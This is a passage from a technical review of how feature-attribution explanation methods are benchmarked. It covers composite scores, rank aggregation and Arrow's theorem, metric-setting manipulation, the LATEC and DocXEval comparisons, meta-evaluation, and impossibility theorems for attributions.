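Belaid and colleagues call the overall score "comprehensibility", a term that earlier researchers used for the effort people need to interpret a model correctly. They calculate it without measuring anyone's effort. They assume that each test a method fails creates extra work for the user, such as running the method several times or checking for an attack.

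This is a plausible account of what a careful expert would do. But Belaid and colleagues designed the benchmark for people who run a tool once with its default settings, and they will misread the explanation rather than do the extra checks. Failures also take different amounts of work to fix. Repeating an unstable calculation is easy, while ruling out a model that hides its bias may be impossible from the outside. And a user can misunderstand an explanation that passes every test. For these reasons, "average test score" would be a more accurate name.

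The website also plots this score against running time and highlights the methods that no other method beats on both, which is more useful than the score alone. KernelSHAP, for example, scores 0.2 points higher than the permutation method but takes an average of 328 seconds per test instead of 20. Users can restrict the comparison to methods that support their model and then see every test that a method failed. A developer who wants to know whether a tool will break on a particular task will learn more from that list than from the average.

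### Benchmarks that keep the scores separate

In OpenXAI, Agarwal and colleagues publish leaderboards for individual metrics and don't combine them into one score. The benchmark has eight datasets, each with a logistic regression model and a neural network. It measures faithfulness and stability on the first 1,000 test cases of each dataset, then compares the results for majority and minority groups. On Adult Income, a dataset about people's earnings, the PGU scores of SHAP and Gradient×Input differed noticeably between men and women. An overall average would hide this difference, because a method could score well while explaining decisions about women less accurately.

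With separate leaderboards, users have to decide what to do when the results conflict. For logistic regression, Integrated Gradients had the best average stability, while LIME was faithful but unstable. OpenXAI doesn't recommend one over the other. This is inconvenient for beginners, but they can at least see the conflict.

A leaderboard can still mislead if its labels are too brief. For logistic regression on HELOC, the dataset of credit applicants, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients both had a rank correlation of 1.000 with the correct explanation, while Gradient×Input had 0.291. But on this kind of model the standard version of Integrated Gradients should resemble Gradient×Input, so OpenXAI probably uses a variant that leaves out the final multiplication. Someone who picked Integrated Gradients because of this leaderboard and then installed the standard version could get quite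 different explanations.

The M4 benchmark focuses on faithfulness but covers several kinds of data, such as images and text, so it can show whether a method's rank holds across them. BEExAI supports large-scale comparisons of post-hoc methods on a selected set of metrics. XAIB, from 2025, also includes explanations that are not attributions, which create a more basic problem for a common scale.

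### Counterfactuals and examples

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would alter the model's decision. Suppose a clinic admits every patient who scores 50 or more on the cough-and-fever model, and a patient with both symptoms scores 90. One counterfactual is "without the fever, the score would have been 10 and the clinic would have sent you home". Another is "without the cough, the score would have been 0". Both are correct, but each describes a different patient, (1,0) or (0,1), and neither divides the 90 points between the symptoms.

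Infidelity can't score a counterfactual, because the formula requires an attribution for each feature. An evaluator could convert the fever counterfactual into a vector by giving 1 to each feature that changes and 0 to the rest. This produces 0 for Cough and 1 for Fever, which fails Compare-xAI's test because Cough should rank higher. The failure comes entirely from the conversion, since the counterfactual shows only that removing fever would change the decision, not that fever is the more important symptom.

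Counterfactuals need other tests. An evaluator can check whether the suggested change alters the decision, how large the change is, how many features it involves, and whether a person could make it. None of these tests applies to an attribution vector like (50, 40), which doesn't suggest any change.

Example-based explanations are further still from attributions. They might show a doctor the three past patients the model treats as most similar to the current one. They list cases rather than features, and the designer chooses how many to show. A sensible test would check whether the model handles those patients in the same way, or whether removing them from the training data changes its prediction. A benchmark can cover all three kinds of explanation if it has separate metrics for each. But the scores would only be comparable within one kind, because finding similar patients and predicting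 the effect of removing a symptom are different abilities.

Counterfactual researchers have also done little comparative testing. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) found that only 40 of 100 papers proposing a method reported any comparison, and those 40 include papers that only compared versions of their own algorithm. The survey recommends an agreed set of measures based on tests with users. That would be a benchmark for one kind of explanation, which is a more realistic goal than a scale for all of them.

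### Averaging ranks

Metrics for the same kind of explanation can still have incompatible units, as infidelity and faithfulness correlation do. A common solution is to rank the methods on each metric and average the ranks. In the example below, two metrics rank four methods in the order A, B, C, D, and a third ranks them B, C, D, A.

| Method | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 | Average rank, all four methods | Average rank, A and B only |
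|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 | **1.33** |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | **1.67** | 1.67 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 | – |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 | – |

If only A and B enter, A wins. If C and D enter as well, B wins, although every metric still ranks A and B in the same order as before. This happens because C and D, neither of which comes close to winning, land between B and A on the third metric and widen B's lead there from one place to three.

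This could easily happen in practice because attribution methods come in families. A benchmark may include several versions of SHAP or several ways of smoothing the gradient. The inventor of B could enter two slightly worse variants of it as C and D, and B would move into first place without anyone falsifying a result.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no way of combining rankings avoids every problem of this kind. His theorem is about voting, but metrics can take the place of voters and attribution methods the place of candidates. It applies whenever there are at least three methods, the metrics may rank them in any order, and the rule must always produce a complete and consistent ranking. Arrow considered two further conditions:

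- If every metric places A above B, the final ranking does too.
- The final order of A and B depends only on how each metric orders A and B.

He showed that the only rules that meet both conditions copy one metric's ranking and ignore the others. Rank averaging meets the first condition but breaks the second, as the example shows. A majority vote between each pair of methods meets both, but it doesn't always produce a ranking. If three metrics give the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

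The theorem covers rules that use only the order of the methods. Compare-xAI averages scores instead, so adding a method never changes the order of those already on the list. But averaging requires someone to decide how the scores compare. A simple average counts ten points of fragility the same as ten points of fidelity, and it is hard to see what would justify that except a particular user's needs.

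If each metric is rescaled so that the best method gets 1 and the worst gets 0, the result again depends on which methods are compared. Suppose A scores 10 and 4 on two metrics, and B scores 8 and 5. After rescaling, each method gets a 1 and a 0, so they tie at 0.5. If a third method then enters with scores of 0 and 4, B's rescaled score on the first metric rises from 0 to 0.8, so B averages 0.9 while A stays at 0.5.

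Ranks also discard the size of each difference. On Adult Income with logistic regression, OpenXAI reports a PGI of 0.126 for LIME, 0.124 for the plain gradient and 0.062 for Gradient×Input. Ranking these three methods 1, 2 and 3 would give LIME's lead of 0.002 over the gradient the same weight as the gradient's lead of 0.062 over Gradient×Input.

Multi-task benchmarks, which rank AI models on many tasks, have the same difficulty, with tasks in place of metrics. If every task ranked the models in the same order, any reasonable rule for combining the results would return that order. The more the tasks disagree, the more the winner depends on the rule and on which other models are included. Benchmark designers cover many properties to make the ranking more trustworthy, but this also tends to increase disagreement.

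### Choosing settings that favour one method

A researcher can also influence a ranking through the settings of a single metric. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, tested how far this could go without using any setting that a reviewer would question. They used a deletion test, in which a lower score is better. They varied three settings, choosing the options from common practice:

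- the number of pixels removed at each step (three options)
- the replacement for those pixels, which was one of two kinds of random noise or a blurred copy of the image
- whether to rescale the attributions first

This gives 18 combinations. The team compared the plain gradient, KernelSHAP and LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation), which passes the model's output back through the network and divides it among the inputs. For each method, they looked for settings that improved its score relative to the other two. The table shows the results for 500 chest X-rays from the PneumoniaMNIST dataset.

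| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Plain gradient | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method (starting settings) | **21.31** | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | **43.53** | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Plain gradient | 25.86 | **19.61** | 19.99 |
| KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | **19.55** |

Any of the three methods could come first, depending on the row, even though the models, images and attribution methods were the same in every row. An author who reported only one row would be describing a standard experiment. Some wins are narrow, though. KernelSHAP and the plain gradient are only about 0.4 apart in the last two rows, and the paper gives no margin of error for these scores.

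The manipulation was less successful on the other three datasets. On MNIST (handwritten digits), tuning could put either LRP or the plain gradient first, but not KernelSHAP. On FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and ImageNet, the plain gradient stayed first in all three tuned comparisons, although on ImageNet its lead over KernelSHAP shrank from 3.8 points to less than half a point. The paper's strongest claim, that the outcome can change completely, therefore holds for one of the four datasets in these comparisons.

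The team also tuned the settings for each method separately. LRP's score on MNIST fell from 25.20 to 7.86, and the plain gradient's fell from 20.23 to 6.80. The tuned scores can't be compared with each other because they may come from different settings. But a careless author could put a new method's tuned score next to older scores copied from other papers, which would make the new method look far better.

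Some metrics give authors fewer settings to choose. Wickstrøm and colleagues point out that localisation metrics usually have one or none, while faithfulness metrics have at least three. Scores for faithfulness, the property that researchers most want to measure, are therefore among the easiest to manipulate.

### Averaging over the settings

As a defence, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank. An evaluator ranks the methods under every combination of settings on an agreed list, then averages the ranks, so a method can no longer win by doing well under only one combination.

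The plain gradient came first on three of the four datasets under the starting settings, but across the full list of settings it had the worst average rank on all four. Over all datasets, LRP scored 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and the plain gradient 0.41, where lower is better. An author who followed common practice in good faith could therefore have recommended the method that did worst overall.

LRP's lead over KernelSHAP is too small to mean much, since the ranks varied widely from one combination to another. The reported spread of zero for LRP on ImageNet is also an error. With three methods, each rank is 0, 0.33 or 0.67 on this scale, so LRP's ranks must have varied to average 0.26.

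With this defence, researchers must choose a list of settings instead of a single one. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the list takes expertise and that a badly chosen list could make manipulation easier. For example, adding several similar kinds of blur would favour methods that do well with blurring. The calculation also takes a lot of computing, because the number of combinations multiplies with each new setting. The team notes that the result also depends on which methods are compared, because the calculation averages ranks. They suggest an open database of benchmark results, which would let others see the individual scores behind an average.

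Averaging also treats every setting on the list as equally valid. That is reasonable for the number of pixels removed at each step, which is mostly a technical matter, but less so for the replacement value, because a user who needs a specific comparison gains nothing from an average over several others.

A common benchmark is a simpler protection against authors tuning a test to suit their own method, because its organisers can fix the settings before anyone submits a method. But the organisers still have to choose those settings, and on the chest X-rays their choice could have made any of the three methods win.

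## How far metrics and rankings agree

If several metrics measured the same property well, they would rank attribution methods in roughly the same order. Researchers have checked this on photographs, 3D scans, documents and tables, and found that metrics for the same property often rank methods differently. Rankings also vary with the kind of input, and a method that comes last on one kind can come first on another.

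### Comparing two rankings

The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of methods and *d* is the difference between a method's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. Suppose one metric ranks four methods A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, C, D, A. Method A moves three places and the others move one each, so Σd² is 12 and ρ is −0.2. With so few methods, one displaced method can lower ρ this much even though both metrics agree on the order of the other three.

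In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2020), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues correlated the scores of several metrics for the accuracy of image explanations and concluded that the metrics didn't seem to measure the same property. Scores also depended heavily on details such as whether the evaluator replaced pixels with zeros or with noise. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues reported similar disagreement between metrics on tabular data in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023).

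*Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) repeated the analysis with 14 metrics and eight image datasets and confirmed the 2020 finding. The metrics' definitions partly explain this result. Some metrics delete the top-ranked pixels first, which tests only the top of an attribution vector. Others start with the bottom-ranked pixels and test only the bottom, and still others use the whole vector. An explanation that found the most important pixels but scrambled the rest would do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

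### LATEC: 17 methods and 20 metrics

The largest of these comparisons is LATEC, the benchmark in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. It covers photographs and other flat images, 3D medical scans (volumes), and point clouds, which are sets of points in space that describe an object's surface. For each kind of input, it uses three datasets and three networks, one of them a transformer. Of the 17 methods it tests, 14 are ordinary attribution methods and three use a transformer's attention weights, the numbers that control how much each part of the input influences the others. Of its 20 metrics, 11 measure faithfulness, six measure robustness (another name for stability) and three measure complexity.

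Attention methods work only on transformers, and Grad-CAM and the two related methods don't work on point clouds. That leaves 7,560 valid combinations of method, metric, dataset and network. The team published all 378,000 scores, 50 per combination.

To measure conflict, the team compared the ranks that different metrics for the same property gave each method. They used Levene's test, which compares the spread of two sets of numbers, to check whether those ranks were closer together than random ranks would be. On images, the ranks were significantly closer in 44% of cases for faithfulness and 40% for robustness. In the remaining cases, the spread was not significantly narrower than chance. This doesn't prove that the ranks were random, since 11 ranks are a small sample, but the spread was wide. On a ResNet50, the standard deviation of a method's faithfulness ranks averaged 3.35 places, compared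 with about 4 for ranks drawn at random from 1 to 14.

Disagreement between metrics barely changed across datasets and networks, but it varied greatly between attribution methods. Faithfulness metrics always agreed about Expected Gradients and never about occlusion. They were mostly consistent about KernelSHAP on images because nearly all of them ranked it near the bottom.

### The evaluation scheme

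The LATEC team objects to the common practice of averaging a few normalised scores, because one unusual metric can dominate the result and the average hides any conflict. They propose four steps instead:

1. For each metric, dataset and network, standardise the scores and take each method's median.
2. Average these medians over the datasets and networks for one kind of input.
3. Rank the methods separately on each metric.
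4. Report each method's mean and median rank for a property, together with the standard deviation of its ranks.

The standard deviation is the most useful addition. On images, Guided Backpropagation and LRP Attention have almost the same mean faithfulness rank, 7.6 and 7.5. But Guided Backpropagation comes first on faithfulness correlation and last on ROAD, while LRP Attention comes 16th on faithfulness correlation and first on ROAD. Their standard deviations of 5.3 and 6.0 show that neither method is consistently average.

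The mean rank has the weaknesses of any average of ranks, and it also depends on which metrics researchers have invented. Six of the 11 faithfulness metrics remove or restore features in order of importance, so a method that suits this kind of test has an advantage.

### Which methods held up

The table gives the mean faithfulness rank of seven methods, where lower is better.

| Method | Images (17 methods) | Volumes (17 methods) | Point clouds (14 methods) |
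|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT SHAP | **4.8** | 9.4 | 8.2 |
| Expected Gradients | 5.9 | **7.0** | 8.0 |
| DeepLIFT | 7.5 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7.5 | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 8.0 | 12.8 | – |
| KernelSHAP | 14.3 | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| LIME | 14.7 | 8.8 | **5.2** |

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* recommends Expected Gradients as a first choice. This method averages Integrated Gradients over many reference inputs, so the user doesn't have to pick one. On images, it ranked second for faithfulness and first for robustness, but last on all three complexity metrics. On point clouds, it ranked in the middle for both faithfulness and robustness, which doesn't fit the paper's claim that it is consistently among the top methods.

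The volume column calls for some caution because faithfulness correlation, faithfulness estimate and monotonicity correlation rank all 17 methods in the same order there, although their rankings differ widely on images. Ranks 3 to 8 and 13 to 16 also follow the order in which the paper lists the methods. Most likely, many methods tied on these metrics and the software broke the ties by list order. Without the three metrics, Expected Gradients moves from fourth to second on volumes, which supports the team's case, and LIME's mean rank worsens from 8.8 to 11.0.

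LIME's change in rank between images and point clouds doesn't depend on this problem. It had the worst mean rank of 17 methods on images and the best of 14 on point clouds. The team attributes the poor image result to input size and the difficulty of dividing an image into suitable segments.

### Do rankings carry over to new data?

In the LATEC benchmark, rankings usually carried over between datasets and networks within the same kind of input. The main exceptions were Grad-CAM and its relatives, which depend on what a network's late layers represent, and LRP, which needs different rules for transformers.

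Gevaert and colleagues found that metric results varied substantially between their eight datasets. Results of the weight-randomisation test varied too, so a method that passes it on one dataset may fail it on another. Duan and colleagues' Meta-Rank comparisons point to similar variation. Two differences help reconcile these findings with LATEC's more encouraging ones. The LATEC team expects rankings to transfer only between datasets of similar size and character, and Gevaert's datasets range from small images to large ones. LATEC also pools many inputs and metrics, which smooths out differences that a single deletion test would show.

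Both studies cast doubt on choosing a method by its theory. DeepLIFT SHAP averages DeepLIFT over many references to approximate Shapley values, which takes more computation. Gevaert and colleagues found that whether it did better than plain DeepLIFT depended on the dataset. In LATEC, DeepLIFT SHAP likewise ranks above DeepLIFT on images but below it on volumes and point clouds. KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT SHAP and Expected Gradients all approximate Shapley values, yet their mean faithfulness ranks on images are 14.3, 4.8 and 5.9. Gevaert and colleagues advise people to run the metrics on their own data and model, and to check whether a slower method is worth the extra computation.

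Methods can also keep the same ranking while their quality changes a lot. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, measured how well attributions ranked features by their effect on a model's output. The average correlation was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME on house prices, but only 0.29 and 0.31 on wine quality. LIME scored higher on both datasets, but the ranking alone doesn't show that both methods were much less accurate on wine quality. With only two methods, the order would also match by chance half the time.

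### Documents and tables

The newest large comparison, *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 methods with 17 metrics on eight datasets and four models that read scanned documents. The tasks were to classify documents, label items such as the total on a receipt, and answer questions about a page.

Their result is more favourable to the metrics. Five faithfulness metrics correlated strongly with each other: sufficiency, faithfulness correlation, two metrics based on deletion curves, and faithfulness estimate, which correlates each feature's attribution with the change in output from removing that feature. Sensitivity-n, which is similar to faithfulness correlation, agreed moderately with the others, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65. Infidelity and monotonicity didn't correlate with any other faithfulness metric.

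Those two metrics failed to agree with the others because they gave most explanations the same or nearly the same score. Monotonicity gives a 1 if the output keeps moving in the same direction as features change in order of importance, and a 0 otherwise. Even a tiny reversal results in a 0, and most explanations got one. Infidelity gave almost identical scores to all the methods except the two based on attention. This result applies only to the version of infidelity that Saifullah and colleagues used, which adds random noise to the inputs. Yeh and colleagues used perturbations that fitted the question, and their infidelity scores did separate good explanations from bad ones.

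The strong agreement may not carry over to other data either. In LATEC's published ranks for images, any two of deletion, faithfulness correlation and faithfulness estimate correlate at only 0.2 to 0.3. One likely reason for the difference is that DocXEval's methods and most of its metrics use the same features (whole words and image patches) and the same reference values. This removes a major source of disagreement, but it also favours any method that works by removing those features. Occlusion, one such method, ranked in the middle on LATEC's images but had the best overall faithfulness in DocXEval.

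Even methods that scored well gave different explanations of the same model. Occlusion, raw attention and Integrated Gradients were the three strongest methods overall. On one dataset of scanned pages, up to 80% of the features that raw attention ranked as most important came from the image of the page, while most of those that Integrated Gradients ranked highest came from the text.

A May 2026 study of tabular data shows more directly how a method can share its logic with a metric. Pereira and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and Feature Ablation (occlusion applied to table columns) on 32 datasets. Depending on the group of models, the average faithfulness estimate was 0.79 to 0.99 for Feature Ablation, 0.21 to 0.57 for KernelSHAP and −0.10 to 0.50 for LIME. On selectivity, a deletion test, the three methods were nearly tied, with averages of 0.52, 0.53 and 0.52 in one typical group.

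Pereira and colleagues suspect that Feature Ablation did so well on faithfulness estimate because both rely on similar perturbations. The metric measures how well attributions correlate with the changes in output when features are perturbed, and Feature Ablation's attributions are almost exactly those changes. If both used the same reference value and removed columns one at a time, the correlation would be 1 for any model.

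### Testing the metrics themselves

When two metrics conflict, it would help to evaluate the metrics themselves, which researchers call meta-evaluation. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, distinguish reliability from validity. A reliable metric gives similar results under similar conditions, while a valid one measures the property it is supposed to measure. Checking validity requires the correct explanation, which is rarely available, so their tool, MetaQuantus, tests reliability.

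MetaQuantus tests a metric by disturbing the input or the network. The evaluator first adds noise of at most 0.001 to each pixel, or multiplies each of the network's weights by a random number very close to 1, so that the predicted class stays the same. A good metric should then give nearly the same scores and keep the attribution methods in the same order. Next, the evaluator adds enough noise to change the predicted class, and the scores should get worse. MetaQuantus measures both kinds of behaviour in two ways and averages the four results into one number between 0 and 1.

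On ImageNet, the ten metrics scored between 0.48 (faithfulness correlation) and 0.70 (pixel flipping, a deletion test), where a perfect score is 1. A perfect score is hard to reach partly because one of the four components is a p-value, which averages 0.5 when the differences between the scores are due to chance alone.

The ranking component measures how often a metric gives a method the same rank after a small disturbance. Pixel flipping did so about 71% of the time, and faithfulness correlation about 34%. The ImageNet test compared three methods, so random shuffling would leave a method in place 33% of the time. For a single image, faithfulness correlation's ranking was therefore no more repeatable than chance. Averaging over many images should help, but this version is too unreliable for picking the best explanation for one photograph.

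A metric can do well in MetaQuantus without evaluating the explanation at all. For example, a metric that only returned the model's confidence in the predicted class would do well, because small noise would hardly affect that confidence and large noise would lower it. Yet it would give every attribution method the same score.

The complexity metrics are repeatable and agree with each other, but they may be measuring the wrong thing. The entropy formula kept every method in the same order after small disturbances, which is perfect reliability on that component. In LATEC, the three complexity metrics agreed in every case. Yet the LATEC team doesn't trust them on large images, because all three treat each pixel separately and so reward a few scattered pixels and penalise a compact patch. Grad-CAM's heatmaps scored among the more complex ones, although the team found them more localised and less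 noisy to look at.

### Noise or different quantities?

Faithfulness metrics could disagree because they are noisy measurements of one quantity, or because they reliably measure different quantities, as a thermometer and a barometer do. Averaging their scores would reduce the noise in the first case but give a meaningless number in the second.

Some of the disagreement is certainly noise. Faithfulness correlation's unstable rankings are one sign of this. Another is that Gevaert and colleagues got a clearer signal on large images when they removed whole segments instead of scattered pixels in a test of the same kind. But noise can't explain all of the disagreement. In the cough-and-fever model, the evaluator can calculate every score exactly, and infidelity still favours occlusion under single removals and Shapley values under joint ones. Shanklin and colleagues generalise this point by rewriting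 eight faithfulness metrics in a common form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. The remaining differences lie in what each metric defines as success, which the general idea of faithfulness doesn't specify.

LATEC's image results suggest that part of the disagreement between metrics may be systematic error, rather than random noise or a legitimate difference in what they measure. Averaging over more images won't remove this kind of error. In the published ranks, the correlation between insertion and deletion is 0.81, although insertion tests whether the top features are enough to support the prediction and deletion tests whether the prediction depends on them. The correlation between deletion and ROAD is −0.18, although both remove the top features and differ mainly in how they fill the gaps. The opposite pattern would be more likely if the metrics disagreed because they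 test different things. The top six methods on ROAD are Grad-CAM, its two relatives and the three attention methods, all of which tend to produce coarse heatmaps. That fits Song and colleagues' finding that merely blurring a heatmap usually improves its ROAD score.

Three kinds of evidence would separate these explanations. One is how well each metric agrees with itself. An evaluator can score the same methods twice, on different images and with new random seeds, and correlate the two rankings. Call this the metric's reliability. A standard formula from psychology then gives an approximate limit on how well two metrics can agree:

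observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

If two metrics each have a reliability of 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.5 is consistent with both measuring exactly the same thing. If each has a reliability of 0.9 and they correlate at 0.3, the true correlation is about 0.33, so noise is not the main reason they disagree.

Random noise shrinks as the evaluator adds images, so disagreement that stays constant must have another cause. LATEC combines nine pairs of dataset and network for each kind of input, yet Guided Backpropagation still comes first on one faithfulness metric and last on another. Random noise is therefore unlikely to explain the largest disagreements.

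To tell whether metrics disagree because they measure different quantities or because some are systematically wrong, evaluators need models for which several of these quantities are known exactly. They could use each metric to score the exact drops in output from removing single features, the exact Shapley values, and blurred copies of both. A sound metric should give the best score to the vector that matches the quantity it is meant to measure, and worse scores to the blurred copies. Infidelity meets the first condition in the cough-and-fever model. If a metric favored the blurred copies on a larger model, it would be wrong, and its disagreement with other metrics would not be evidence that it measures something else worth knowing.

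## Theorems that limit a common scale

Even with a sound metric for every quantity, a universal ranking would need methods that do well in every setting. Three theorems from 2022 show that this isn't always possible. Unlike Arrow's theorem, which concerns how to combine rankings, they concern what an explanation can do. Each is a worst-case result, proving that explanations fail on some model or question but not that they fail on typical models.

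### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight common methods work in the same basic way. Each method makes altered copies of the input, which together form its neighbourhood, and fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour on those copies. The formula is usually a weighted sum of the features, and the weights are the attributions.

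| Method | How it alters the input | What the formula has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Adds vanishingly small noise | The model's gradient |
| SmoothGrad | Adds noise | The model's gradient |
| C-LIME (LIME with continuous noise) | Adds noise | The model's output |
| Gradient×Input | Shrinks all features together by a tiny amount | The model's gradient |
| Integrated Gradients | Shrinks all features together by a random amount | The model's gradient |
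| LIME | Switches off sets of features, favouring copies close to the input | The model's output |
| KernelSHAP | Switches off sets of features, with Shapley weights | The model's output |
| Occlusion | Switches off one feature at a time | The drop in output |

Their "no free lunch" theorem assumes almost nothing about the model. Let G be the set of formulas an explanation may use, and let ℓ(f, g, x) be the error of formula *g* at input *x*, which is zero only if *g* matches the model *f* there. The distance between the model and the formulas is the worst error of the best formula:

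d(f, G) = min over g in G of [max over x of ℓ(f, g, x)]

The theorem is that every explanation *g*, however well it fits one neighbourhood, has a largest error of at least d(f, G) in some other neighbourhood.

To prove this, Han and colleagues find the point in the input space where *g* has its largest error. That error is at least d(f, G), because no formula in G has a smaller maximum error. They then use the straight line from the original input to this point as the second neighbourhood.

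The infidelity scores for the cough-and-fever model already showed this pattern. Occlusion's vector is exact only when one symptom is removed, and the Shapley vector is exact only when both are. The theorem adds a limit on how well any formula can do.

No weighted sum, even with a constant added, can fit all four possible patients (both symptoms, cough only, fever only and neither). Any such formula gives "both" and "neither" the same total score as "cough only" and "fever only". In the model these totals are 90 and 10, so the formula's four errors add up to at least 80, and at least one of them is 20 or more. The formula 50·Cough + 40·Fever − 20 reaches this limit, with an error of exactly 20 for every patient.

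The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The line in the proof can extend across the whole input space, so the second neighbourhood may not be local in the ordinary sense. A user who only cares about small changes may never need an explanation that works there.

The experiments by Han and colleagues are more relevant to benchmarks. They trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, then altered the features that each method ranked least important. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input did best. When they added noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. They found the same pattern on a second dataset and with other models.

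The theorem therefore rules out a method that describes the model best in every neighbourhood, unless the model is as simple as the explanation. A benchmark can still rank methods for one chosen neighbourhood. But Han and colleagues point out that the best explanation is then the one fitted to that neighbourhood and loss, so for these eight methods the designer's choice of neighbourhood and loss largely determines which ranks first. The benchmark would still be useful for comparing the speed and accuracy of estimation, or for testing methods outside the framework, such as Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT.

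Han and colleagues also propose a test for choosing between methods. If the model is a weighted sum, the explanation should return its weights. On continuous data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass this test. The other five return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. Preferring the weights is reasonable, but it is not a strong reason to reject those five, since a user who knows the input can recover each weight by dividing by the feature's value, unless that value is zero.

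### Attributions that add up can hide the direction of an effect

Many people prefer SHAP and Integrated Gradients because both have two attractive mathematical properties. They are complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over the reference:

Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − average of f over the reference

They are also linear. If the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

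Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a method with these properties can leave its user no better off than guessing. The user asks a question about the model's behaviour near the input, such as whether the score would rise or fall if one feature increased. The user sees only the attributions and answers by any rule, including one that tosses a coin. Let *Spec* be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models for which "rises" is correct, and *Sens* the lowest over all models for which "falls" is correct. Then:

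Spec + Sens ≤ 1

Tossing a coin already gives ½ + ½, and always answering "rises" gives 1 + 0.

The theorem assumes that the reference includes some values outside the range that the question covers. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Reasonably large neural networks with ReLU units, a standard building block, satisfy the second assumption.

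Two loan models that each use one feature, the applicant's number of credit accounts, are enough to show the problem. The applicant has five accounts, and the reference applicant has none.

| Credit accounts | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 (applicant) | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 12 | 8 |

Every complete method attributes 10 − 0 = 10 to the accounts in both models, but a sixth account would raise the applicant's score in model A and lower it in model B. If a user sees "10" and answers "falls" with probability *p*, the answer is right with probability 1 − *p* for model A and *p* for model B. These two probabilities add up to 1.

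The general proof works in the same way. Bilodeau and colleagues keep the model's behaviour near the input fixed and change it farther away until the average over the reference produces whatever attribution they want. Linearity lets them do this one feature at a time. Two models with opposite local behaviour can therefore receive the same attribution, and two with identical local behaviour can receive different ones.

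A positive attribution therefore doesn't guarantee that increasing the feature will increase the output, and an attribution of zero doesn't guarantee that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that treated Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. The Shapley values alone were not enough to support this conclusion, because a criterion that helps in some combinations and harms in others can also average out to zero. The theorem doesn't show that the conclusion was wrong.

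The worst case need not be typical, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate how often the attribution and the slope differ in sign across the models f(x) = ax² − x, with *a* drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, the slope is positive whenever *a* is above 0.5. With a suitable reference, however, the attribution is positive only when *a* is above a threshold of at least 2, so it has the wrong sign for at least 28.6% of the models. The calculation works only if the reference values average zero, a condition missing from the published statement. If every reference value were 0.9, the signs would differ for only about 1% of the models.

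Their experiments used five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They tested how well attribution methods predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on the images.

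The first question put SHAP and Integrated Gradients at an unnecessary disadvantage. The team assumed that a high attribution meant raising the feature would help, but both methods measure contributions relative to a reference. If the reference in model A is an applicant with six accounts, the applicant with five gets an attribution of −2, although one more account would add 2 points. A user who knows the reference can correct for this, but the team's rule doesn't. This may explain why Integrated Gradients generally did worse when the reference was each feature's average than when it was each feature's minimum, since no input can fall below the minimum. The theorem covers every rule for reading the attributions, so this weakness affects only the experiments.

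Bilodeau and colleagues also claim that the plain gradient always detects whether the output is sensitive to a feature, provided the range of changes is small enough. This is true for any single model with a gradient, but in their proof the range depends on the model. If the user fixes the range first, a rich set of models will include one that is flat at the input but rises within that range. The gradient at the input is zero for both that model and a constant one, so it can't distinguish them.

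Their practical advice is to define the task first and then test the model on it directly. The loan applicant can learn the effect of a sixth account by running the model once with six accounts. If the question is whether any change within a range matters, the user can try random values from that range. For one feature, Bilodeau and colleagues give the chance of detecting an effect as:

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

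Here *n* is the number of runs, *ε* is the smallest change in output that matters, *δ* is the size of the range, and *L* is the fastest rate at which the output can change. If *L* is 1 and the user is looking for a 1% change in output within a 5% change in the feature, five runs give a 92% chance of finding it. For ten features that can all change together, the paper's estimate is about 20,000 runs for a chance above 90%. Testing this way is practical for a small table but not for every combination of pixels in a photograph, so users still need a way to decide which features to test.

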